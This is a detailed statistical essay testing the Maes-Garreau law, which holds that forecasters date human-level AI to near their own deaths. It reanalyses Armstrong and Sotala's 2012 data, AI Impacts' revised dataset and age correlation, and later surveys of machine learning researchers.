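Armstrong and Sotala tested the law twice in 2012, first informally under a blog post in August and then in their published paper. Both times, fewer than a quarter of the predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, and they concluded that the law did not hold. Their data rule out anything like the perfect match Brooks remembered from Maes's talk. But they never worked out how many dates would fall near death by chance, so it is hard to say much about looser forms of the law.

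### The MIRI dataset

Armstrong and Sotala used 257 predictions about AI, made between the 1950s and 2012. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered them from the literature for the Singularity Institute. Ninety-five gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong left out claims that AI is impossible, since they contain no date to analyse. Leaving them out makes the weak version of the law look slightly better supported than it is, because people who think AI is impossible do not expect to live to see it.

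Few of the predictors had simply named a year. Some gave ranges or probabilities, and some were talking about machines rather more or less capable than a person. To make the predictions comparable, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, which he called the "median" date. Armstrong, in *AI timeline prediction data*, published the rules he had used:

- For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
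- If the predictor named a year by which AI was 50 percent likely, he took that year.
- For a collection of expert opinions, he took the date given by the median expert.
- If the predictor dated only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date without adjusting it.

Some statements did not fit neatly into any of these. "Within thirty years" could mean a range starting now or a single date thirty years away, so Armstrong read extracts from the sources to decide which was meant. He also invited other people to code the predictions, and released a copy of the data without his own estimates to avoid influencing them.

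These decisions can change the result of an age test. Suppose a fifty-year-old says in 2000 that AI will arrive within thirty years. If we treat this as a date, she expects AI in 2030, the year she would turn eighty, which fits the strong version exactly. If we treat it as a range, her date becomes 2015, fifteen years before her expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a more extreme case. People who expect AI "in about 100 years" and people who expect it "within about 100 years" probably mean similar things, but the midpoint rule could put their dates fifty years apart.

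A few of the 95 entries were summary results from large surveys, which can't be used to compare dates with ages because the respondents have no single birth year. Several people appeared more than once. One entry was Armstrong's own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer stood by. In a talk on the results at the 2012 Singularity Summit, he said he had kept any prediction "in the vicinity of" human-level AI because there were too few to sort by definition.

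### Did most predictors expect to live to see AI?

Armstrong at first thought the database had no ages. He guessed that most of the predictors were not yet in their fifties or sixties, and so had predicted AI would arrive some time before they died. He took this as evidence against the law, although Kelly's formal statement of the law predicts it. The ages were in a file he hadn't been looking at, and Sotala posted an analysis of them in the comments on *AI timeline predictions*.

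Sotala assumed that everyone would die at eighty. Of the 65 predictions he could classify, 31 (48 percent) placed AI before the predictor's expected death. Some people had made several predictions, so he repeated the count using only each person's earliest one. Of these 46 predictions, 19 (41 percent) fell within the predictor's lifetime. The 19 repeat predictions he dropped fit the law better, with 12 falling within the predictor's lifetime. This may be because people who expect AI soon talk about it more often.

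Since Kelly's law requires "most" predictions to fall within the predictor's lifetime, it narrowly fails on both counts. But Sotala's selection of predictions was biased against the law. He included a prediction if he knew the predictor's age, or if the date was so late that the predictor would obviously be dead by then. So if someone of unknown age predicted AI in 2150, he counted the prediction as outside the lifetime, but if they predicted it in 2025, he left it out. The true share of predictions within the lifetime may well be above half.

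### The thirty-seven death gaps

Another reader pointed out that the law is mainly about dates close to the limit, and asked how many there were. Sotala answered with a list of death gaps, again using one prediction per person. It has 37 entries, running from −41 to +184:

| Death gap in years | Number of predictors |
|---|---|
| −41 to −31 | 3 |
| −30 to −21 | 3 |
| −20 to −11 | 3 |
| −10 to −1 | 7 |
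| 0 to 9 | 7 |
| 10 to 19 | 3 |
| 20 to 29 | 1 |
| 30 to 39 | 2 |
| 40 to 49 | 0 |
| 50 to 59 | 4 |
| 75 to 184 | 4 |

Sotala did not explain why the number of people dropped from 46 to 37, but it was probably because he needed an actual age to calculate a gap. His earlier count had 19 dates within the lifetime and 27 outside it, while the list has 18 gaps of zero or less and 19 positive ones. If a date in the expected year of death counts as within the lifetime, he lost one date from inside and eight from outside. We would expect that if he had dropped people who were included earlier only because their dates were so late. The share within the lifetime rises from 41 percent to 49 percent, and the higher figure is probably fairer.

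Most of the predictors did not place AI close to their own expected death. Only six of the 37 predictions, or 16 percent, fall within five years of it, and sixteen fall more than twenty years before or after it.

The gaps are a little less even than Sotala's description, "pretty evenly distributed", suggests. Fourteen fall in the twenty years from −10 to 9, and no twenty-year period entirely outside that range has nearly as many. The median is +2, so the typical predictor expected AI about two years after dying. Someone who already believed in the law could see a cluster here.

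But the hump is broad, with no sharp peak at death itself. Six gaps fall between −5 and 5, compared with seven in the eleven years below that range (−16 to −6) and four in the eleven years above it (6 to 16). If many people had predicted that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, we would expect the middle range to have clearly more gaps than the other two.

Kelly's version of the law is about dates just *before* death, so it matters which side of death a forecast falls on. Nine gaps fall between −10 and 0, more than in any other eleven-year span in the list. Leaving aside the two that are exactly zero, seven people put AI one to ten years before their expected death, and five put it one to ten years after. If each of those twelve people had been equally likely to fall on either side, we would see seven or more on the early side about 39 percent of the time. Within five years of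 death, there are more dates after it (three) than before it (one). This is weak evidence that people pull their forecasts back to just inside their lifetimes.

### How much depends on dying at eighty?

Sotala's list also lets us see how the results change with the assumed lifespan. If we assume everyone lives five years longer, every gap falls by five. (This is only approximate for predictors who were already old, since Sotala treated anyone over eighty as due to die at their current age.)

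| Assumed age at death | Dates within the lifetime | Dates within five years of death |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 11 (30%) | 8 (22%) |
| 75 | 16 (43%) | 9 (24%) |
| 80 | 18 (49%) | 6 (16%) |
| 85 | 21 (57%) | 7 (19%) |
| 90 | 23 (62%) | 3 (8%) |
| 100 | 27 (73%) | 3 (8%) |

Whether the weak version holds depends almost entirely on the assumed age at death. It narrowly fails if predictors die at eighty and holds if they die at eighty-five. If they live to a hundred, as Kelly assumed, nearly three quarters of them predicted human-level AI within their lifetimes.

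The strong version of the law fits the data poorly, since no lifespan in the table puts more than a quarter of the dates within five years of death. At the age Maes chose, in the first row, only eight of the 37 dates are within five years of the predictor's seventieth birthday. By Brooks's account, all the dates Maes looked at matched. Both results could be right, because she was looking at uploading and at a group of people who may have known one another, but the pattern she described did not appear in public predictions of human-level AI.

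### The published test

For the paper, Armstrong and Sotala kept 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Twelve of these, or 22 percent, were within five years of the predictor's expected death in either direction. They concluded that the evidence did not bear out the law, under the heading "Nerds Don't Get Raptured". (The "Rapture of the Nerds" is a joke comparing hopes for the Singularity to the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven.)

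Armstrong and Sotala do not explain why their paper has 55 predictions when the blog post had 37. They most likely put the repeat predictions back. Sotala's first count had 65 predictions, including repeats, and he seems to have dropped about nine people whose ages he didn't know. That would leave about 56, close to the paper's total. But they may also have corrected some of the data in between or estimated lifespans differently, and either could have changed the total.

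If Armstrong and Sotala did restore the repeats, this could explain why the share of predicted dates near death rose. Assuming the original 37 predictions all remained with the same gaps, the 18 added predictions contained six dates within five years of death, as many as the first 37. A few people repeating their predictions could produce this. Kurzweil, for example, appears in the database more than once, and with death assumed at eighty, each repetition of his 2029 date would add another near-perfect example of the law. The blog post's 16 percent avoids this problem and is the better figure, even though it comes from the less formal analysis.

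The difference of six percentage points between the two results may also mean very little. If we treat the predictions as random samples, the margin of error is about twelve points for the 37 predictions and eleven for the 55.

The two versions also define the sign differently. *AI timeline predictions* describes its plot as life expectancy minus time to AI, so a positive number means that the predictor lives to see AI. In the paper and in Sotala's list, a positive number means that the predictor dies first. The count within five years of death is the same either way, but using the wrong sign would reverse the answer to whether predicted dates fall just before or just after death.

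The graph in the paper shows only predictions within thirty years of the predictor's expected death, which makes the points look more concentrated around zero than they are. Cutting Sotala's list in the same way would remove twelve of the 37 gaps, nine of them from people who predicted AI more than thirty years after their expected death. The 22 percent is a share of all 55 predictions, so the cut does not affect it.

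*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), a follow-up paper, repeats that there is "no evidence" for the law. It refers to the 2012 analysis and adds no new comparison of predicted dates with forecasters' ages, so it shouldn't count as a second test.

### How many dates would fall near death by chance?

In his Singularity Summit talk, Armstrong said that if the law were true, there would be "a lot more clumping around zero" on the graph. This is the closest he came to a benchmark, but he did not say how much clumping the law requires or how much we should expect without it.

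Figures like Sotala's can arise even if age has no effect on forecasts. Suppose forecasters are equally likely to be 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70, and equally likely to expect AI in 10, 20, 30, 50 or 100 years, whatever their age. Each of the twenty-five combinations is then equally common. With death at eighty, thirteen combinations (52 percent) put AI within the forecaster's lifetime, and four (16 percent) put it within five years of death. The median gap between AI and death is zero. Sotala's actual figures were 49 percent, 16 percent and a median gap of +2 years.

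The figures in this example are invented, and the close match is partly luck. If the waiting times are instead 15, 20, 25, 30 and 40 years, the share within five years of death rises to 28 percent, even though age still has no influence. Ordinary ages and waiting times produce a median gap near zero and percentages like the ones Armstrong and Sotala reported.

Their percentages would also fit a loose form of the law. If everyone aimed for the end of their own life but typically missed by twenty years, about 20 percent of dates would fall within five years of it. So a result of 22 percent rules out a tight form of the law, which helps in judging Brooks's story about everyone matching, but we can't tell from it whether the law is loosely true or completely false.

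A reader of the blog post saw the problem right away and asked Sotala for a comparison with random pairs of ages and predictions. Sotala replied "Looks roughly like it" and linked to another comment, but gave no figure for the random pairs. He seems to have judged from the list of gaps and his graphs that the real data looked much like what chance would produce.

He may have been right, but we can't confirm it from the list of gaps, because each gap combines an age with a waiting time and we would need the two separately to shuffle them. Armstrong was wary of formal statistics here. When another reader suggested them for his comparison of experts and non-experts, he replied that with so little data and so many possible biases, a formal analysis would give only "a spurious feeling of certainty." That is a reasonable worry about reporting a precise result, but shuffling would not have required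 much precision, and it is hardest to judge by eye whether a cluster is real when the dataset is small.

Sotala did post two graphs that compare people of different ages. One plots age against waiting time, which is the right test of the strong version, but he did not calculate a correlation. The other plots age against the death gap. He observed that younger people were more likely to predict AI within their lifetimes, "which makes sense". Forecasts made without regard to age would produce this pattern, whereas under the strong version young and old people should be about equally likely to expect to see AI. This casual remark is arguably better evidence against the strong version than either of the percentages. It is not conclusive, since old people would tend to err on the late side even under the strong version.

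### Is AI always about twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the other explanation they tested, that people of any age predict AI will arrive in fifteen to twenty-five years. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34 percent) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. In total, 34 of the 95 predictions (36 percent) fell within this ten-year range.

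This matters for the Maes-Garreau law because a fixed waiting time does not depend on the forecaster's age. But Armstrong and Sotala did not test the two explanations against each other, and they did not report the ages of the people who gave the popular answer. If most of those people were around sixty, their predictions would fit both explanations. Nearly two thirds of all the predictions also fell outside the popular range, so something else could have influenced those.

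Armstrong and Sotala called the expert figure "weak evidence". They thought the case was stronger because the same pattern appeared in non-expert predictions and in fifteen predictions that had already failed, most of them made before interest in AI collapsed in the 1980s and 1990s. The failed predictions are less persuasive than they look, because the list could only include predictions whose dates had passed by 2012. A forecast made in 1985 could be on it only if it predicted AI within about 27 years. Longer forecasts from the same period could not yet have failed.

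The popular range could also have arisen without bias. In an online discussion of Armstrong and Sotala's paper, a reader suggested that experts might have been converging on a date before 2050, and that the cluster appeared because so many of the predictions were recent. If many people in 2010 had good reason to expect AI in 2030, they would all have predicted a twenty-year wait without any bias. Armstrong replied that predictors rarely cited one another and that he saw no sign of a consensus. The reader answered, correctly, that people can be influenced by work they read but don't cite, though such influence is difficult to check.

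The usual explanation for why forecasters predict AI about twenty years away is that they don't want to be proved wrong during their careers. Taken literally, this would also make waiting times fall with age. Someone of thirty who plans to retire at sixty-five would have to put AI at least thirty-five years away, while someone of sixty would need only five. So if a test did find that older people predict AI sooner, the forecasters might be thinking about retirement rather than death. A reader of the blog post proposed a simpler version, in which forecasters only need to put AI far enough away for people to forget what they said, which would make the waiting time the same at every age.

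### Does the 2016 correction affect the age test?

One of the paper's main results, its comparison of experts and non-experts, turned out in 2016 to be a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, written for AI Impacts, Grace (2016) noticed that the public dataset had no column dividing people into those two groups. It did have a column labelled "expert authority", one of eight describing how a prediction had been reached. In that column, 62 predictions had the label and 33 did not, the same numbers as the paper's experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had probably misread the column.

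The label seems to have covered both experts who relied on their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had said. An AI researcher who built a careful model would have been counted as a non-expert. Brooks, Kurzweil, I. J. Good and two other AI researchers, Hans Moravec and Jürgen Schmidhuber, were each in both groups. Grace remarks that this overlap makes it less surprising that experts and non-experts make similar predictions.

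The age test did not use this column. Armstrong and Sotala calculated each death gap from only the coded date and the predictor's expected lifespan, and they pooled all the predictors when they counted gaps near zero. Their counts of 6 of 37 and 12 of 55 are therefore unaffected, as are Sotala's counts of dates within the predictor's lifetime.

The correction means that the figure of 21 out of 62 is not really about experts, although the combined figure of 34 out of 95 still stands. Armstrong and Sotala introduced the Maes-Garreau law as a possible reason why *experts* forecast badly, but they never tested experts separately, and they could not have done so with the mislabelled column.

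After the error came to light, Armstrong made a new comparison using AI Impacts' own categories and its edited version of the data. It shows the share of each group that expected AI in 10 to 25 years:

| Group | Predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicting AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
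| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse", but thought that every group except "others" still favoured this range. The preference looks weaker than in 2012, because the overall share is still 36 percent even though the range is about 50 percent wider. But AI Impacts read dates from the predictions differently, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

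The differences between the groups are a bigger concern for the age test than the original error is. Researchers working on human-level AI gave much earlier dates than the "others". If they were also younger on average, this could hide a real Maes-Garreau effect. Armstrong and Sotala did not look at age within each group, and with only 37 people of known age, each group would have been very small.

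The repeated names are also a problem for the age test if they are among the paper's 55 predictions. AI Impacts later removed duplicates, survey summaries and predictions that one person had made less than ten years apart. Along with some other changes, this cut the 95 dated predictions to 65.

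## What did AI Impacts find when it compared age with waiting time?

Sotala posted a graph of age against waiting time but never calculated the correlation. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, later calculated it from a revised version of the same collection and got −0.017, almost exactly zero. This is the most direct test of the strong version of the law using public predictions of human-level AI. The result makes it very unlikely that forecasters in general predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. But the sample is small and contains some very distant dates, so the test could have missed a moderate tendency to do so.

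### How AI Impacts changed the dataset

AI Impacts (2015) published its version of the MIRI dataset in May 2015 and last updated its description in December 2020. It cut the 95 dated predictions to 65 by removing survey summaries, duplicates, predictions repeated within ten years, some entries that did not seem to be about general AI, and some that appeared to have been collected in a biased way it could not correct. It then added a few missing predictions that it knew of. The deleted entries are in the last sheet of its spreadsheet, most with an explanation.

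Removing the surveys should make little difference to an age test. Removing the repeats matters more, because anyone who keeps predicting the same date appears to follow the strong version. The ten-year rule does not catch every repeat, since someone who predicted 2029 in both 1999 and 2010 could still appear twice. Any such pairs would tend to make the correlation more negative, yet it was near zero.

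AI Impacts did not repeat Armstrong and Sotala's tests on the new data, partly because it considered their findings mostly matters of judgment. So there is no revised figure to compare with the 22 percent of predicted dates they found within five years of death.

### Two readings of the same statement

AI Impacts also replaced Armstrong's single "median" date with two readings of each statement. The "minimum probable year" is the earliest year by which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not, so someone who says that AI will exist by 2060 gets a minimum probable year of 2060. The "maximum improbable year" is the latest year by which the statement implies that AI is less likely than not. Someone who says that AI will not be here by 2080 gets a maximum improbable year of 2080 and no minimum probable year. If a person says "in about 2045", both years are 2045.

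Neither reading has to match the date the person has in mind. AI Impacts gives the example of someone who thinks AI will probably arrive by 2020. An interviewer asks her only whether it will probably arrive by 2060. She says yes, so her minimum probable year is recorded as 2060.

This could create a false Maes-Garreau effect. Suppose an interviewer in 2010 asks a fifty-year-old whether she will live to see AI, and she says yes because she expects it in 2025. Her minimum probable year would be about 2040, the year of her expected death at eighty. If interviewers often asked that question, the recorded dates would cluster at people's expected deaths even though nobody had predicted AI for then. Armstrong's midpoint rule would put her date at 2025, halfway between the interview and her expected death.

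The choice of reading also moves the typical date. All the figures in the table come from AI Impacts' revised dataset:

| Reading | Median year | Mean year |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's "median" date | 2030 | 2046 |
| Minimum probable year | 2037 | 2067 |
| Maximum improbable year | 2033 | 2067 |

### What does a correlation of −0.017 rule out?

Taken at face value, the correlation means that older people expected AI very slightly sooner. A straight-line relationship with age would account for about 0.03 percent of the variation in waiting times (the square of the correlation). AI Impacts concludes that the law probably does not hold for human-level AI, and that if it does, it is very weak or some other effect is masking it.

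The reliability of the figure depends on how many people it covers, but AI Impacts does not state how many of the 65 entries had a known age. It also does not state which of its two readings it used for the waiting time. It probably used the minimum probable year, as it did when it correlated waiting times with the years in which people made their predictions. The number of known ages is less certain, but 40 is a reasonable guess and 65 is the maximum. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate a lifespan for 55 of the original 95 predictions, and the same proportion of 65 would be 38. The revision removed some entries that could not have had an age, so the true number may be a little higher.

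With the number of people, we can estimate the margin of error. The usual method converts the correlation r into a quantity whose errors follow a bell curve more closely:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The standard error of z is 1/√(N − 3), where N is the number of people. For r = −0.017, z is also −0.017. With 65 people, the standard error is 0.127, so a 95 percent interval for z runs from −0.266 to 0.232. Converting these limits back into correlations gives −0.26 to 0.23. With 40 people, the interval for the correlation is −0.33 to 0.30.

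If forecasters predict that AI will arrive around the end of their lives, and their predictions typically differ from that date by ten or twenty years, the correlation should be −0.77 or −0.51 respectively, given an age spread of twelve years. Both figures are well outside either interval. If the typical difference is forty years, the correlation should be −0.29, which is just outside the interval for 65 people but inside the one for 40. A partial bias can produce an even weaker correlation, and −0.09 is well inside both intervals. Moderate positive correlations, which would mean that older people expect AI to take longer, are also inside both.

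### How a few distant dates can hide a slope

These intervals can be misleading when the data include extreme values, as the predicted years do. AI Impacts calls its own mean dates "fairly meaningless" because a few extreme predictions influence them so much. A correlation has the same weakness because it depends on how far each person's age and waiting time are from their averages. One very long waiting time can therefore outweigh many ordinary ones.

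The following example has nine forecasters aged 30, 35, 40 and so on up to 70. All nine predict AI for the year they turn eighty, so their waiting times run from 50 years down to 10, and the correlation with age is exactly −1. A tenth forecaster then says that AI will take 500 years. The result depends on how old this person is:

| Age of the tenth forecaster | Ordinary correlation | Rank correlation |
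|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.52 | −1.00 |
| 50 | −0.09 | −0.85 |
| 70 | +0.36 | −0.51 |

When the tenth forecaster is fifty, the ordinary correlation is close to zero, even though the other nine follow the law perfectly. When she is seventy, the correlation has the opposite sign from the one the law predicts.

A rank correlation uses only the order of the answers, from the shortest waiting time to the longest. The person who says 500 years ranks tenth and would still rank tenth if she said 5,000. In the example, the rank correlation stays clearly negative whatever her age. AI Impacts does not report a rank correlation, which would also let it include people who think AI will never arrive, by ranking them last.

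The real predictions include such extreme dates. Seven of Armstrong and Sotala's original 95 fell after 2100, including Armstrong's own prediction of 2207. AI Impacts' comparison of different groups of forecasters appears to cover 59 predictions with a minimum probable year. For their mean to be thirty years later than their median of 2037, the distances above the median must exceed those below it by 59 × 30 = 1,770 years in total. If five predictions accounted for the whole excess, they would lie on average about 350 years after the median.

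In that case, the waiting times would have a standard deviation of roughly a hundred years. With an age spread of twelve years, the correlation would then be only −0.12 even if waiting time fell by one year for each year of age. Because −0.12 is well inside both intervals, the correlation of −0.017 could not rule out such a fall.

The distant dates are also evidence against the law, because a person who expects AI in three centuries is plainly not predicting it for the end of her own life. Outliers could hide a tendency among most forecasters, but they show that the law doesn't hold for all of them. Sotala's list of 37 gaps between predicted AI and death helps to check for such a tendency, because a count of dates near death treats a gap of 184 years the same as one of thirty. Only six of the 37 dates were within five years of death, so there was no tight cluster near death.

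### Age, generation and the year of the prediction

A change of opinion over the roughly six decades that the dataset covers could also hide an effect of age. In this invented example, people made their predictions in either 1970 or 2010:

| Year of prediction | Age | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 30 | 26 |
| 1970 | 40 | 20 |
| 1970 | 50 | 14 |
| 2010 | 50 | 34 |
| 2010 | 60 | 28 |
| 2010 | 70 | 22 |

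Among people who made forecasts in the same year, waiting times fall by 0.6 years for each additional year of age. Across all six people, the correlation is exactly zero, because the 2010 forecasters are older and more pessimistic.

The real data show some sign of such a change. All six predictions from before 1980 had waiting times below the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance about one time in 64. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds little difference between predictions made before and after 2000. It also cites an early survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie, in which 63 respondents gave a median waiting time of fifty years. So the six early predictions may not have been typical of their time.

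We can estimate how much this could matter. AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13 between the year of a prediction and its waiting time, whereas in the invented example it is 0.63. The standard formula for the correlation between age and waiting time, after allowing for the year of prediction, is

(a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

where a is the correlation between age and waiting time (−0.017), b is the one between age and year of prediction, and c is the one between year of prediction and waiting time (0.13). AI Impacts does not report b. If it were as high as 0.5, the adjusted correlation would be about −0.10, and if it were −0.5, the adjusted figure would be +0.06. Changing opinion therefore seems unlikely to have hidden a strong effect. The caveat is that outliers can distort the 0.13 just as they can distort the −0.017.

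No adjustment can fully separate age from generation, because the year of a prediction is always the forecaster's birth year plus her age. For example, a seventy-year-old and a thirty-year-old making predictions in 2010 were born in 1940 and 1980. The older one may have started out in the early years of AI research and lived through its later disappointments. If their waiting times differ, either age or that experience could be the reason.

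The near-zero correlation is particularly hard to reconcile with the strong version of the law. If everyone predicts AI for the year they turn eighty, someone born in 1940 will say 2020 whether we ask her in 1970 or in 2010, so older forecasters will predict shorter waits. We would see the same pattern if each generation had settled on a date early in its career and kept to it, without thinking about death. A strong negative correlation would have been consistent with both explanations. The near-zero result is evidence against both, unless some opposite influence cancelled the effect.

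The mix of professions could have caused that. Grace (2015), who analysed the collection for AI Impacts, notes in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* that different groups gave fairly different predictions. Among predictions made since 2000, the median minimum probable year was 2033 for the 13 researchers working on human-level AI and 2051 for the 16 other AI researchers. AI Impacts did not check whether part of the gap arose because the first group made its predictions earlier.

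Suppose the first group had an average age of forty and the second of fifty-five, with a standard deviation of ten years in each. If their average waiting times differed by eighteen years, like the medians, the difference between the groups would cancel out a fall in waiting time of about two thirds of a year for each year of age within them. The pooled correlation would be zero although both groups showed a substantial Maes-Garreau effect. These ages are invented, but it is plausible that the first group was younger, since a participant in the 2009 online discussion had said that young people who chose to work on human-level AI tended to think it was close. If AI Impacts' result masks an effect, profession is a more likely cause than changing opinion. Calculating the correlation separately within each group would test this, although 13 people would give a very wide margin of error.

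### Which versions of the law does the result count against?

One way to measure the strength of the evidence is to ask how much more likely a correlation of −0.017 would be if age made no difference than if some version of the law were true. The table uses an age spread of twelve years and the same bell-curve approximation as the intervals:

| What forecasters do | Expected correlation | Evidence for no age effect, 40 ages | Evidence for no age effect, 65 ages |
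|---|---|---|---|
| Aim for their expected death and typically miss by 20 years | −0.51 | nearly 300 to 1 | over 10,000 to 1 |
| Aim for their expected death and typically miss by 40 years | −0.29 | 4 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| Move 30% of the way there, with a 10-year spread from other causes | −0.34 | 8 to 1 | 33 to 1 |
| Move 30% of the way there, with a 40-year spread from other causes | −0.09 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

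The largest ratios are too large to take literally, given the outliers and the mix of professions. Still, the pattern in the first row should be easy to detect, and neither AI Impacts nor Sotala found it. The evidence on the looser form in the second row is moderate at best, and the last row barely favors either side. Forecasters could be shifting their dates by a few years towards their own deaths, and a sample of this size would be unlikely to reveal it.

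A one-sided bias, in which only people who would otherwise predict AI after their deaths move their dates earlier, is also hard to detect by comparing age with waiting time. It would mostly affect older forecasters, so a dataset with few of them might show only a slight correlation. Death gaps would show it better, but AI Impacts did not calculate them.

The result hardly bears on the weak version at all, since a young enough group could satisfy it with a correlation of zero.

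AI Impacts also treats the result as evidence that wishful thinking does not strongly influence predictions of AI. This conclusion is stronger than the correlation supports, because wishful thinking that affected all ages equally would not change the correlation. AI Impacts suggests looking for such an effect by testing whether people who expect human-level AI to be good for society also expect it sooner.

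## Do surveys and more recent forecasts show a link with age?

The tests described so far rely on people who chose to announce a date. Surveys also include people who would not have volunteered a prediction, and everyone answers similar questions. Few surveys about AI recorded respondents' ages, but two surveys of machine learning researchers recorded how long each person had been in research or out of university. Neither showed a significant link between that length of time and the predicted date, but both could have missed a moderate one.

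### How much earlier are public statements?

AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar groups. It expected the public statements to give earlier dates, because people with exciting news or a strong agenda are more likely to speak up. It could calculate a single difference for four of the surveys. The survey median was later than the public statements in three of these, by 7, 11 and 23 years, and two years earlier in the fourth, so the surveys gave dates about ten years later on average. In the other three, the survey median fell within the range of the comparable statements.

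These figures are rough because AI Impacts matched the groups only loosely, and two of the four differences come from a set of interviews that it counted both as a survey and as public statements. The true gap could also be larger, since surveys often record the year by which a person thinks AI is as likely as not to arrive, while people speaking publicly may name a later year than they have in mind.

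The gap between public statements and surveys matters for the weak version of the law. Of the 37 people on Sotala's list, 49 percent predicted AI by the time they would turn eighty. If each of the 37 would have given a date ten years later in a survey, that share would fall to 30 percent, because the later dates have the same effect on the count as assuming that everyone dies at seventy. So public statements probably exaggerate how many people expect to live to see AI.

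Shifting every forecast by ten years would not change the correlation between age and waiting time. But the correlation could be misleading if the decision to speak publicly depends on both age and opinion. In the 2009 online discussion, a participant said that many researchers who had lived through the 1980s avoided public predictions. If those who stayed silent mostly expected a long wait, the public record would make older people look more optimistic than they are, which could create a false Maes-Garreau effect.

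Surveys have selection problems too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that surveys of AI researchers may include too many who are optimistic about the field.

### Surveys that did not ask for ages

For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) asked 35 people at a machine intelligence conference when there would be a 50 percent chance of a machine that could substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. The median answer was 2050, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2040 to 2080. The questionnaire also covered people's fields and how much they had thought about the subject, but not their ages.

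Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, collected 170 responses from four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be a 50 percent chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and the median answer was 2040. They did not ask for ages either, but they describe one group, drawn from the hundred most cited living authors in AI, as senior and older than the average academic.

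The 29 respondents from this older group gave a median of 2050. If a typical member was sixty, he would have been ninety-seven by then, so the group as a whole does not seem to have predicted AI for the end of its members' lives. The most comparable group, 26 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence who were also published AI researchers, gave the same median. People who had attended conferences on human-level AI gave 2040, but they differed from the older group in their enthusiasm for the subject and probably also in age. With so few replies and no individual ages, this is only slight evidence against the strong version.

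*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes two larger surveys that AI Impacts ran, with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. In an online discussion of the 2022 results, a participant familiar with the data said that it did not include ages, only how long people had worked in their area of AI. Another participant plotted experience against expected wait and found almost no relationship. More experienced researchers tended to expect a slightly longer wait, the opposite of what the strong version predicts.

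### Do researchers with longer careers expect AI sooner?

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first AI Impacts survey, conducted in 2016. The 352 respondents were researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences. Most estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance of this within 45 years.

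Grace and colleagues measured seniority by the number of years since a person had started a PhD. They estimated how the predicted waiting time varied with seniority, after allowing for gender, citations, the wording of the question and the region of undergraduate study. They also compared the seniority of respondents with that of a random sample of non-respondents, and found only a small difference.

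*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey, run in 2019, with usable forecasts from 289 researchers. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that, by 2060, machines could do over 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The survey used the number of years since a person's undergraduate degree as a stand-in for age.

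Both teams worked with the logarithm of the waiting time, so their results convert into percentage changes. The table shows the change that goes with one standard deviation more experience. (This assumes that Zhang and colleagues scaled their measure in the same way as the earlier team.)

| Survey | Measure of experience | Change in waiting time | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Years since starting a PhD | 10% longer | 15% shorter to 42% longer |
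| 2019 | Years since undergraduate degree | 9% shorter | 21% shorter to 6% longer |

The two estimates have opposite signs, and neither is clearly different from zero. Under the strong version of the law, a researcher with fifty years left to live expects AI in fifty years, and one who is eight years older expects it in forty-two, which is 16 percent sooner. If eight years is one standard deviation of experience, the 2016 interval just excludes an effect of this size, but the 2019 interval includes it.

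An average of the two estimates, weighted by precision, suggests that researchers with one standard deviation more experience expect AI about 4 percent sooner. The interval runs from 16 percent sooner to 9 percent later, and the strong version of the law predicts an effect right at the edge of this interval. A partial bias, in which people shift their forecasts 30 percent of the way towards the end of their own lives, would shorten the expected wait by only about 5 percent, which is consistent with the surveys.

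This is less decisive than we might expect from several hundred people, partly because the respondents were probably of similar age, since their median career length in 2016 was only six years. Probably few of them were also old enough to have a reason to bring their predicted dates forward to within their own lifetimes.

### Larger influences on the answers

Researchers' forecasts varied far more with where they had studied than with how long ago. In the 2016 survey, people with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected AI to outperform humans at every task in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with degrees from North America. Differences in life expectancy can't explain this 44-year gap.

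The wording of a question can determine whether a prediction falls within someone's lifetime. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every *task* by 2047. Others, randomly chosen to answer a question about every *occupation*, put the 50 percent date at 2116. A thirty-year-old in 2023 would be 54 on the first date and 123 on the second. Grace and colleagues point out that the two events are very similar and that it is unclear why the answers are so far apart.

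A subtler change in how the question was asked had a similar effect. Respondents who named the year by which AI would have a 50 percent chance of existing gave a combined forecast of 17 years. Those who gave the probability that AI would exist after a fixed number of years gave a combined forecast of 34 years. A 55-year-old who expects to live to 80 would expect to be alive for the first date but not the second.

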